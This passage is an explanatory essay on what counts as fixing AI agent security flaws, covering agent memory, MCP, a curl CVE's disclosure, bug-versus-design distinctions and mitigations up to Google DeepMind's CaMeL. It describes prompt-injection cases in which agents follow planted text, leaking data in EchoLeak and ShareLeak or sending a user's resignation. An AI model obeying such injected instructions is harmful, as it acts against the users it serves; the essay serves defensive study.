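# What counts as a fix when an AI agent's vulnerability lies in its design

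## How AI agents store and use information, and how security flaws are normally repaired

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, and often to stored memory, so that it can act as well as answer. For example, an agent can change a delivery address, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it. Like any other software, agents have security flaws. Many are mistakes in code, which software projects have a settled routine for repairing. Others lie in the design, so an attacker can exploit the program even when it does exactly what its builders specified. It is harder to say what would count as fixing a design flaw. The answer depends on how agents handle information and on the assumptions behind the usual repair routine.

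### One request through an agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle customer messages. A customer, Lena Ortiz, writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for a new one at her usual address. On its own, the model can only produce text and has no record of earlier conversations, so a program around it runs tools and supplies stored information. The program combines the shop's instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, some of the shop's stored records, and Lena's message into one long text, the prompt. The model processes this text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and continues it one likely token at a time. When the continuation is a tool call, such as a request to look up an order, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. After a few rounds, the agent has found the order, booked a shipment to 14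 Mill Lane and written Lena a reply.

The shop's instructions and Lena's message serve different purposes, but the model receives them as a single stream of text. Developers can label each part, but the labels are also text in that stream.

A customer's full history would rarely fit in the prompt, so the program has to choose which stored items to include. This step, called retrieval, usually works by score. The software turns each stored item and Lena's message into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings. It then scores each item by how close its embedding is to the message's and puts the closest few items into the prompt. Many products add other signals. The current version of Mem0's agent memory software combines closeness in meaning, shared keywords and shared entities (the people, places or products that both texts mention) into one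 score between 0 and 1. The keywords and entities can only raise the rank of items that the search by meaning has already found.

An item can score highly because it resembles the question, even if it is no longer true. *Agent memory*, a 2026 overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium, recommends storing details such as date, version and owner with each document, so that an obsolete source does not compete directly with a current one.

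### Flat memory and graph memory

The simplest way to store what an agent learns is as separate text records, here called flat memory. One record might read "Lena Ortiz's delivery address is 14 Mill Lane." *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first version of the Mem0 software kept such records up to date. After each exchange, a language model extracted the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the software fetched the ten most similar stored facts, and the model chose whether to add the new fact, update or delete an old one, or change nothing. If Lena wrote that she had moved to 3 Harbour Street, the model could replace the old address in her record.

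Mem0 has since dropped that step. Its current software only adds entries, so both of Lena's addresses stay in the store, and where her kettle is sent depends on which one is ranked first. The company credits the whole redesign, which also changed retrieval, with raising its score on LoCoMo, a test of recall over long conversations, from 71.4 to 91.6.

Picking the newest record would not always help. In their survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations in which a new fact appears to contradict an old one, and warn against handling them all with a newest-wins rule. Lena may have moved, she may be correcting a street name that the agent got wrong, or both addresses may be valid because she takes weekday parcels at her office. Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues also point out that flat records typically treat each entry as self-contained,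 which makes it hard to represent how facts relate.

Graph memory stores those relations explicitly. Each entity is a node, and labelled links connect the nodes. For example, a link labelled *has delivery address* connects Lena Ortiz to 14 Mill Lane. Other links connect Lena to her order and the order to the kettle. If Lena moved to Harbour Street, the graph version of Mem0 that Chhikara and colleagues tested would add a new link and mark the old one as invalid without erasing it, so the agent could still work out where a parcel went in March. That version retrieved information in two ways. One found the node that best matched a name in the question and followed its links in both directions. The other compared the whole question with every stored relation and returned those with similarity scores above a threshold, highest first.

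A graph is most useful when everything about Lena is attached to one node, but source material seldom names her consistently. One message has "Lena Ortiz", another "L. Ortiz", and an invoice "Dr. Lena Ortiz". *Less is More* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a graph that holds "LLM", "LLMs" and "Large Language Models" as separate entities because the model that built it did not connect each new mention with the earlier ones. Entity merging joins such duplicates. When software decides that two mentions refer to the same thing, it keeps one node, adds the other's description to it and moves the other's links to it. If one node held Lena's address and the other her order, the merged node holds both.

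Neo4j's *Entity resolution and deduplication*, part of a database company's documentation, shows how such a decision can work in practice. The software first strips each name down, removing titles and punctuation, so that "Dr. Lena Ortiz" and "Lena Ortiz" become identical. It then looks for candidates of the same type, comparing people only with people. An exact match scores 1.0. Most other pairs get a weighted sum:

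score = 0.45 × similarity of spelling + 0.40 × similarity of embeddings + 0.15 × similarity of context

Special rules cover acronyms, very short names and names that contain one another. By default, the software automatically merges two nodes if their score is 0.90 or more. If the score is between 0.85 and 0.90, it keeps both nodes and adds a provisional link for a person to review. Below 0.85, it creates a separate node. Neo4j describes the thresholds as a policy to tune on real data, because a missed match splits information about one person across several nodes, while a false match can attach one person's statements to someone else.

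Developers have good reasons to merge. Zheng and colleagues combined merging with a filter for erroneous relations, which removed about 40% of the entities and relations in their graphs and improved the answers from four graph-based retrieval methods. The case for graphs in general is less settled. Nguyen and colleagues cite controlled comparisons in which results depended on basic system settings as well as graph structure. Mem0 removed graph memory from its open-source software and kept a simpler form on its hosted service. According to Mem0's *Graph Memory*, the hosted version stores each distinct entity once, connects all the memories that mention it, and ranks those memories higher when a question also mentions it. This design falls between a flat store and a full graph, and it uses both merging and ranking.

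### Prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol

Because instructions and data share one stream, text from outside can work as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database from ever treating input as a command. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation to enforce, so David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable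 in the same way. If an agent saves a planted sentence to memory, the sentence can influence later conversations long after the original document has gone.

The harm an injection can do depends on which tools the model can use. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside systems. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation about a year later (SiliconANGLE, *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements*, 2026). In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic presented it as a replacement for separate integrations. Alongside the July 2026 version, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits.

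In MCP's terms, the shop's agent application is the host. Inside it, a client exchanges messages with a server, which might be a program run by the delivery company. The server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it expects. To book Lena's parcel, the client sends a request with the name of the booking tool and the address, and the server returns a result that is added to the model's text. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes MCP tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model itself can select and invoke them. The Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool, and it treats a tool's description as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. But the protocol cannot enforce these principles itself and leaves enforcement to application developers.

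### An ordinary flaw, from report to update

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, divides the handling of a security flaw into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. A flaw in curl, a widely used program and code library for transferring data over networks, went through these phases in the winter of 2025–26.

curl has an option that lets a user "pin" a server, so that curl should accept the connection only if the server presents a particular public key. curl's *CVE-2025-13034* describes a gap in this check. If the connection used the newer QUIC protocol with one particular combination of libraries, and the user had switched off the standard certificate check, curl skipped the comparison and could miss an impostor. Over the older HTTP/1 and HTTP/2 the check worked.

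According to *curl CVE-2025-13034* (Stenberg, 2026), Stanislav Fort of Aisle Research reported the flaw to the curl project on November 9, 2025, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote the patch. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), on Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, describes how the project normally handled such reports at the time. A report stayed private between the reporter and a security team of seven maintainers, who first checked whether the problem was real. Most reports failed this check. For a valid report, the team and the reporter agreed on a severity and worked out a first patch. If the severity was low or medium, as it was for this flaw (medium), the developers put the patch into curl's public code without mentioning security, so that it would get some testing before the next release.

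Everyone who knew about the flaw was expected to keep quiet until publication, a period called the embargo. An embargo gives the supplier time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of the problem, and the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) list it among the common elements of disclosure policies. On December 30 the curl project told a closed mailing list of operating-system distributors, who package curl for their own users. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-13034 curl* (2025), an entry in that distributor's bug tracker, is dated the next day and has a deadline of January 7. On January 7 the project released curl 8.18.0 with the fix. In an advisory published the same day, it explained the mistake and told users to upgrade or, failing that, to build curl with a different encryption library or avoid HTTP/3.

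curl has since narrowed its use of embargoes. Its current policy asks reporters to take flaws of low or medium severity straight to the public issue tracker, and keeps private handling for the more serious ones.

The number in the advisory's title, CVE-2025-13034, comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public system that gives each disclosed vulnerability its own identifier so that people can refer to it unambiguously. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers, each within a stated scope, and publish a record for each vulnerability. curl is a CNA for its own flaws. It reserved the number two days after Fort's report and published the record on January 8, according to OpenCVE's *No QUIC certificate pinning with GnuTLS* (2026). The advisory also carries the label CWE-295, "Improper Certificate Validation", from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue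 of types of weakness. Flaws in many unrelated products can share this label.

A release protects users only once they install it. Many people get curl with their operating system and depend on its makers for updates. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-13034* (2026) lists a repaired package for Ubuntu 25.10, for which the distributor patched the older curl 8.14.1 instead of moving to 8.18.0. Ubuntu 25.04 had reached end of life and got no fix. Debian's *CVE-2025-13034* marks two older releases as never affected because their versions of curl predate the faulty code. It lists one newer release as still vulnerable and notes that the issue is minor.

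All of this worked because four things were true of curl. First, the flaw had an identifiable supplier, so Fort knew whom to tell, and the people he told could write the patch and assign the number. Second, a known version contained the flaw, and Debian could even identify the code change that had introduced it. Third, a later version did not contain the flaw, so most users only needed to know to upgrade to 8.18.0. Fourth, a test could tell the two versions apart, because under the stated conditions a flawed copy accepts a server with the wrong key and a repaired copy refuses it. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for design flaws in AI agents.

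## The difference between an implementation bug and a design flaw

An implementation bug is a security weakness that exists because the code departs from its design. A design flaw is a security weakness that remains even when the code does exactly what its design specifies. Curl's pinning vulnerability was an implementation bug. The design was to compare the server's key with the pinned one, but the code skipped the comparison under certain conditions. A version that always makes the comparison does not have this weakness.

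The distinction is older than AI agents. *Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) was written for the IEEE Computer Society, which wanted to shift some attention from bugs to flaws. It defines a bug as a problem in the implementation and a flaw as the result of a mistake or oversight in the design. It also notes that a flaw can take concrete form in code. A dangerous line could therefore be either a bug or a flaw, and telling which requires knowing what the line was supposed to do. That information may be in a specification, in the documentation, or only in the maintainers' heads.

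### A bug in a graph memory

Graphiti is a framework for building graph memories for AI agents. An agent can limit a search of the graph to certain types of entity, such as people or orders. Graphiti runs the search with a query in Cypher, a language for graph databases. Before version 0.28.2, it inserted the names of the requested types, called labels, into the query without checking them. Anyone who controlled a label could therefore alter the query, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-32247* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2504* (2026), a fuller advisory, rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10 and explains that an attacker could read data outside the intended search, change or delete data, and cross the boundaries between groups that share a database.

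A filter by type is supposed to narrow a search. The weakness in Graphiti's filter is a bug because it would not have existed if the code had treated each label only as a label. Graphiti works with several databases, and its code for one of them, Kuzu, is good evidence for this. That code already passed labels as parameters, which kept them separate from the query's commands, and it did the same job without the weakness.

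The repair followed the usual routine. Version 0.28.2 of Graphiti checks labels when it receives a filter and again when it builds the query. The CVE record, published on March 12, 2026, lists the version users should install. NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, classifies the flaw under CWE-943, a category for query injection that isn't specific to AI.

### A control missing from the design

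The case of Mem0's memory software is less clear. In version 1.0.0 of its self-hosted server, the function for deleting memories checked neither who was calling (authentication) nor whether that caller was entitled to delete those memories (authorisation). According to OSV's *CVE-2026-31241* (2026), anyone who could reach the server could erase any user's memories. If Lena's shop had run such a server on an open network, a stranger could have wiped her history. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the severity as medium, at 6.5, in *CVE-2026-31241* (2026).

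One way to tell a bug from a design flaw is to check whether the code departs from its design. Mem0's deployment guide told users that the server had no authentication and that the default configuration was meant for local development. It told them to put a reverse proxy, a separate program that receives outside requests first and can demand a password, in front of the server before exposing it to a network. The server did what its documentation said and was still vulnerable, so by this test, taken literally, the weakness is a design flaw. But it is hardly a deep architectural problem, because login checks are routine and a programmer can add one in front of a single function.

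MITRE's *CWE-306*, the entry for missing authentication in its catalogue of weakness types, calls the cause an "omission", meaning that the designers left out a security measure. CVE Find's *CWE-304 Detail* (2006), which reproduces the catalogue's entry for software that has an authentication procedure but skips a step, places the cause in implementation instead. Mem0's flaw is an omission in the design, but a small amount of code can repair it, so it falls between an implementation bug and a flaw that runs through the whole structure.

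When a design omits a check, someone has to decide on the rule before anyone can write the check. Mem0 settled its rules in stages. Earlier builds allowed open access if the operator had set no key, but the current setup guide describes authentication as on by default. An upgraded server without a key now refuses protected requests until the operator configures authentication. Operators can still switch authentication off, although Mem0 warns them never to do so in production.

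Authentication alone did not limit what each caller could do. NVD's *CVE-2026-49948 Detail* describes a later flaw in which the server checked a caller's key but not the caller's role, so any user with a key could change the model settings for everyone. Mem0's *fix(server): harden self-hosted server* (2026) closed this gap and also restricted bulk deletion of memories to administrators. The developers merged it on June 5, more than three weeks after the CVE record for the deletion flaw appeared. The deletion flaw's record lists missing authorisation as well as missing authentication, and it names no fixed version.

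### A model that cannot separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is the clearest case of a weakness that can exist even when the code is correct. Suppose an outsider adds a sentence to the delivery company's tracking note for Lena's parcel that tells the shop's agent to change the address. If the model requests the change, the program makes it, and the parcel goes to the wrong place even though the code contains no mistake.

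David C's argument for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that prompt injection differs from SQL injection, has four premises:

1. SQL injection, cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page) and buffer overflows (overrunning an area of memory) share a cause with one another and, at first sight, with prompt injection: a system handles data as if it were instructions.
2. In the older cases, the machine processes data and instructions differently. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query.
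3. Because that difference exists, a mitigation can enforce it at the root. Parameterised queries do so in databases, and some ARM processors tag memory according to its purpose.
4. A language model has no such difference to enforce.

David C infers that the available defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. Developers can scan for injection attempts, train models to prioritise the real instructions, or mark which parts of the prompt are data. Each defence can lower the success rate of attacks, but none rules them out as parameterised queries rule out SQL injection. David C therefore recommends thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable".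 On this view, developers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and should avoid using a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Training makes models tend to treat marked text differently, but their mechanism does not enforce the distinction, so an attacker can keep rephrasing until the tendency fails. The premise also concerns current models, and David C concludes only that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated. The developer Simon Willison, quoted by Williams (2026) in *Unpacking Prompt Injection*, goes further and says that prompt injection "isn't a bug at all" but an inherent property of how the models work.

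MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the CWE catalogue's entry for prompt injection, files the weakness under command injection, lists both design and implementation as possible origins, and rates sanitising user input as highly effective. David C, by contrast, warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. An example in MITRE's entry suggests how both views can be right. A program asks a model to compare two weakness types and inserts their catalogue numbers into the prompt. The program can reject anything that is not a well-formed number, which leaves an attacker no room to write a sentence. A shop cannot do the same with customers' messages, because it needs to accept free text. Sanitising works where an application does not need free text from outsiders, but most agents do need it.

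### Whether every bug is a design choice

One objection to the distinction is that almost any bug can be redescribed as a design flaw, because a programmer who forgets a check is working within a design that allows checks to be forgotten. Arce and colleagues include the failure to keep data strictly separate from control instructions in their list of ten design flaws, and they give SQL injection as an example of the result. By that standard, Graphiti's weakness was a design flaw too, because somebody chose to build queries by joining pieces of text and the code correctly implemented that choice.

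The objection is right that the answer depends on which design one means, and for Graphiti the two answers lead to different repairs. If the design is "the filter narrows a search to these types", the code broke it, and checking the labels is enough. But if the design is "build the query by joining text", the code followed it, and the remedy is to use interfaces that accept structured values instead of text that mixes data and commands, as Arce and colleagues recommend. The changes OSV lists for version 0.28.2 are all checks on input. They remove the reported weakness, but a programmer who writes a new query in the old style will have to remember to check the labels again.

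The test gives a stable answer only if it is always applied at the same level, and the most useful level is the job that each component does for the others. A broader statement, such as "untrusted text cannot authorise an action", is an invariant: a security property that must hold on every path through the system. It doesn't specify which component must enforce it. If the test counted invariants as part of the design, every breach would be a bug, including prompt injection. At the level of components, Graphiti's case is a bug because its filter failed at its job. The shop's agent has a design flaw. Its tool fetched the note, its program assembled the prompt and its model predicted a continuation, as each was meant to, but untrusted text still authorised an action because the design gave no component the job of preventing it.

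### A documented setting that became a vulnerability

Another difficulty is that the stated design can change while the code stays the same. Langroid, a framework for building applications on language models, includes an agent that answers questions about tables. The model writes a short Python expression, which the program evaluates. In May 2025 an advisory warned that an outsider who could influence the expression might run their own code. OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025) reports that the developers responded by sanitising expressions by default in version 0.53.15 and adding warnings to the documentation.

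Users who needed more freedom could turn the sanitising off. Langroid's *Code Injection Protection with full_eval Flag* said that this setting "removes all protection" and should be used only when all input came from trusted sources. The exposure was therefore documented behaviour for anyone who relied on that page.

On July 9, 2026, the same setting received a vulnerability record with the maximum severity of 10.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026) describes the mode as an attempt to confine the expression, but one that left Python's built-in functions accessible, and lists version 0.65.2 as the fix. In *Beyond the Patch*, Garware (2026) tested the setting and found the exposure in 0.65.1 and two much earlier releases, but a harmless probe no longer succeeded in 0.65.2. Garware does not count the earlier advisories as failed fixes, because they dealt with the default mode, and writes that the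 2026 advisory "reclassified" the exposure in trusted mode as a vulnerability.

The documentation implies that trusted mode offers no protection, in which case the code was correct and the danger lay in the design. The vulnerability record implies that trusted mode is supposed to confine the expression, in which case the confinement was faulty and the weakness was a bug. The code alone doesn't show which reading is right. The record's reading is more convincing in practice, because the documentation's condition is hard for an agent to meet. Even if a company trusts all its employees, it may give the model a supplier's spreadsheet, and the model then writes the expression after reading text from both.

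Documentation has never reliably prevented this kind of reclassification. MITRE cites a 2022 study that reported 56 vulnerabilities in industrial control products from ten vendors and called the products "insecure by design". Several of the vendors had used no authentication for critical functions. So a verdict from the bug/design test holds only for a particular version, judged against a particular statement of what that version was meant to do.

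### Whether the fault lies in the model or the application

If an attacker misleads a language model that is working as intended, the fault may lie with whoever built an application around it. NVIDIA's post *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues this by comparing the model to the database in a blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts data bit by bit through a carelessly built application. The database answers every query correctly, and the vulnerability is in the application that passed the queries on.

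NVIDIA proposes that anyone who wants to assign a CVE to a model ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and repair it. NVIDIA answers no to both questions in almost all cases. When attackers copy a model by querying it, recover its training data or steer it with hostile prompts, they exploit ordinary inference, and any model is open to such attacks if access to it is unrestricted. When malicious code runs as a model loads, the fault is in the file format or the loading software. The one exception is a model deliberately poisoned during training, because it is a distinct file that users can identify and replace.

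This account matches David C's view of the model but not his view of the comparison. Programmers can fix the careless application in NVIDIA's example by switching to parameterised queries, but an application that passes a customer's message to a model has no equivalent fix. NVIDIA attributes some attacks to "system design flaws", meaning applications that expose a model without access control, monitoring of queries or filtering of output. The shop's agent could have all three and still act on the tracking note, because its access control admits the delivery company's tool, the note may resemble many others, and a change of address is a normal output.

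NVIDIA's second question also causes trouble when asked about applications. An agent that reads outside text and can take consequential actions shares its weakness with every other agent built that way, so the answer is again no. The reasoning that exempts the model would then exempt the application too, leaving a real weakness with no entry anywhere. The post also doesn't explain who should act when a framework or protocol encourages the pattern and its supplier considers the behaviour intended, as happened with MCP. NVIDIA gives a good reason to look beyond the model, but its argument assumes that the surrounding application contains something discrete to fix.

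### What the distinction predicts

The test is useful for predicting whether a local code change can be enough. Such a change can fix a bug, because the design already describes the right behaviour and the code only has to match it. It can also add a missing control, once someone has decided who may do what. If the flaw is in how components work together, changing one of them may block a particular attack while the design still permits others.

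Graphiti illustrates the prediction in a single product. Attackers could exploit the bug without direct access to the server if a language model used Graphiti through MCP, because text that the model read could induce it to make the harmful search. Version 0.28.2 prevents labels from altering the query. It does not prevent outside text from inducing the model to run a different, well-formed search, and no change to the query code could. For people unable to upgrade, OSV suggests keeping Graphiti's tools away from models that process untrusted text. That workaround addresses the model's weakness, but it would remove memory search from an agent that must read customers' messages.

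A maintainer can use the test to decide where to look. If a memory system joins the records of two different people exactly as its entity-merging rule specifies, correcting the code that applies the rule will not help. The maintainer has to change the rule, or limit what the rest of the agent may do with a merged record. The test does not predict severity. Langroid's flaw had the highest possible severity score, and one release was enough to stop the published attack. The test also does not show that a particular patch is adequate, as Mem0's second round of access checks shows.

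## Kinds of remedy, from blocking one exploit to changing the design

Suppose the shop learns that a sentence in a tracking note made its agent send Lena's kettle to a stranger. It can respond in five ways:

1. **Blocking the reported trigger.** The trigger is the specific input or action with which someone demonstrated the flaw. The shop stops that sentence, or the route by which it reached the agent, from working again.
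2. **Filters or model training.** The shop screens notes for text that looks like an instruction, or switches to a model trained to ignore such text.
3. **Limiting what a compromised agent can do.** The agent may still obey the note, but it can ship only to addresses on the customer's account.
4. **Redesign that restores an invariant.** The shop rebuilds the agent so that nothing in a tracking note can influence where a parcel goes.
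5. **Removing the capability or changing the default.** The shop takes away the booking tool, or leaves automatic booking off unless someone turns it on.

Filters and training make exploitation rarer, and limits make it less harmful. All three are mitigations, because they leave the cause in place. Whether a restriction is a limit or a redesign depends on the invariant, the property the system must guarantee. Letting the agent ship only to addresses on the account is a redesign if the invariant is that no parcel goes to a stranger. It is only a limit if the invariant is that planted text can't change the destination, because a planted sentence could still send Lena's kettle to her office when she wanted it at home.

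### Blocking the trigger: EchoLeak and ShareLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak. As Rilton Franzone recounts in Hackread's *You can't patch your way out of prompt injection*, the attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot about their inbox, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions and leaked private data, without the recipient clicking anything. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10.

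Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could change the service for everyone at once. In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft describes the flaw as "fully mitigated" and says users don't need to do anything. Microsoft also reported that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. But an outsider can't tell from the words "fully mitigated" whether Microsoft blocked one route, improved a filter or changed how Copilot treats email.

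ShareLeak was a flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that researchers at Capsule Security found that text typed into a form could make a connected agent send customer data to an attacker's email address. Salesforce patched a similar flaw in its own agents, which read submissions to a public sales form. Claw Times, a news aggregator, dates Capsule's report to Microsoft to November 24, 2025 and the patch to January 15, 2026. A week later Microsoft published the CVE record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), with a severity of 7.5. The record marks the product as a hosted service and has a dash in place of a version number.

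Accounts of the patch differ. Franzone writes in Hackread that it closed the specific hole, but that Capsule's research showed how an agent with authorised actions could still be steered towards exposing data. Claw Times says the patch "didn't hold", citing Capsule's testing, in which Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious but did not stop the data from leaving. This shows that the filter was weak, but not that the original attack still worked after January 15.

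The history of the two products supports Franzone's reading. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* traces an earlier prompt injection problem in Copilot Studio to February 2025. Microsoft fixed that case, but the researchers expected people to find other ways in, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*. Capsule reported ShareLeak nine months later. A year after EchoLeak, the security firm Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which let an attacker steal emails and files after a single click. Microsoft's advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*, again uses the phrase "fully mitigated". In August 2026 Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw that Varonis had found, in which a crafted link could expose a user's data (OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026)).

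None of this proves that an earlier patch failed. The patch for EchoLeak may have stopped that attack permanently, and SearchLeak combined an injection with two ordinary web bugs, which programmers can fix completely. But "fully mitigated" described only one numbered vulnerability. The assistant still read strangers' text and had access to private data, and the next team could exploit that underlying weakness.

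### Filters and model training

A supplier can also try to stop attacks that nobody has reported yet. OpenAI described such an effort in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which concerns its browser agent, a system that reads web pages, clicks and types on a user's behalf. The company trained a language model to attack the agent, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successes and failures. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator returns how the agent would reason and act in response. The attacking model then revises the injection and tries again, several times, before settling on a final version. It has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's private reasoning.

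One attack it found used an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against attacks like this one and released it to all Atlas users. The company also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

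Training a model on many attacks does more than blocking one trigger, since the model may also resist variations on those attacks. However, OpenAI gave no figures for how often attacks succeeded before and after the update, and it acknowledged that prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging".

Simple defences can still let many attacks through. *CapLite* (2026) tested the defences built into AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks while some of the data they read contains planted instructions. With a defence that repeats the user's request to the model, 969 of 7,432 attacks (13%) on eight small models still succeeded.

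Even a much better filter may not be good enough. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%. The arithmetic is on Willison's side. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes *n* of them succeeds at least once with probability

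1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes things worse for the defender, and a supplier who notices the failures can block the account, which makes them better. OpenAI is betting on that second effect when it speaks of raising the cost of an attack. A filter is therefore worth most where attempts are expensive or easy to notice, and least where an attacker can practise on a private copy of the product.

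### Limiting what a compromised agent can do

Another approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together allow an agent to leak data: it can read private information, it takes in text from strangers, and it can send information out. EchoLeak involved all three. In Hackread, Franzone advises removing one of them.

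Franzone leads AI engineering at a legal-research company, whose agents have to read contracts and court filings written by strangers. When an agent summarises a filing, it can read only that document and has no open channel to the internet, so an instruction hidden in the filing can't make it send data out. The instruction could still distort the summary a lawyer relies on, because the limit only controls where data goes.

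A common limit is to require a person's confirmation before any important action. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider this for an email assistant. The user has asked for an email and expects to review it, so confirming is a small burden on a desktop computer, but a larger one on a voice device. Confirmation would prevent many attacks if users stayed vigilant, but tired users may approve anything, and even careful ones can miss data hidden in non-printing characters.

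Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose asking for approval less often by sorting actions according to risk. An agent could list calendar events after a basic check. Moving a file to a shared folder would need a quick confirmation if untrusted data had influenced the request. Sending an email or transferring money would need full checks and approval by more than one factor. They also point out a limit of sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do on a computer. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible email.

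### Design patterns that restrict untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they ask which narrower agents could. Their starting principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six design patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

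The strictest design is the *action-selector*. The model translates a customer's message into one of a fixed set of actions, such as fetching a link to the latest order. It never receives the result, so a sentence planted in the order data cannot affect it. However, the agent also cannot use what it finds, and it will refuse reasonable requests that its developers did not foresee.

*Plan-then-execute* lets the agent read results, but only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. If the shop's agent has planned to read a tracking note and book a parcel, the note cannot add a refund to the plan, though it may still change the content of a planned action. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a boss. An injection in the calendar can rewrite the whole email but cannot change the recipient, which the assistant fixed in advance.

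In the *map-reduce* pattern, a separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. An agent collecting invoices, for example, could use a separate model to check whether each file is an invoice. An attacker could still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could do the same by sending a fake invoice. The malicious file cannot influence how the agent treats the other files.

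The *dual LLM* pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, generalises this. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass around without reading their contents. *Code-then-execute* goes further by having the privileged model write the whole plan as a computer program.

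The last pattern, *context minimisation*, deals with hostile users. A customer who asks for a quote on a car might add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the message into a database query, then deletes the message before the model writes its reply, so the instruction is no longer in the model's context.

All six patterns limit an agent's flexibility by design. An agent that answers questions from a database normally reads the results of one query to decide whether it needs another, which it can't do if the developers stop the model from reading the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of agent, and the losses vary. An email assistant loses little, because its choice of actions should seldom depend on what strangers write. Committing to a plan in advance can be difficult for an assistant that sorts files on a computer, because the right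 next command may depend on what the last one found.

### How CaMeL works

The most detailed example of a redesign is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It responds to a gap in the dual LLM pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the document goes to the attacker even though the plan is correct.

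CaMeL closes the gap by keeping track of where each value came from. In the shop, it would work as follows.

First, the privileged model reads Lena's request and nothing else, and writes a plan in a restricted version of the Python programming language. The plan might look like this:

```
order = find_order(customer)
note = get_tracking_note(order)
damage = quarantined_model("What damage is reported?", note)
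address = get_account_address(customer)
book_shipment(order, address, comment=damage)
```

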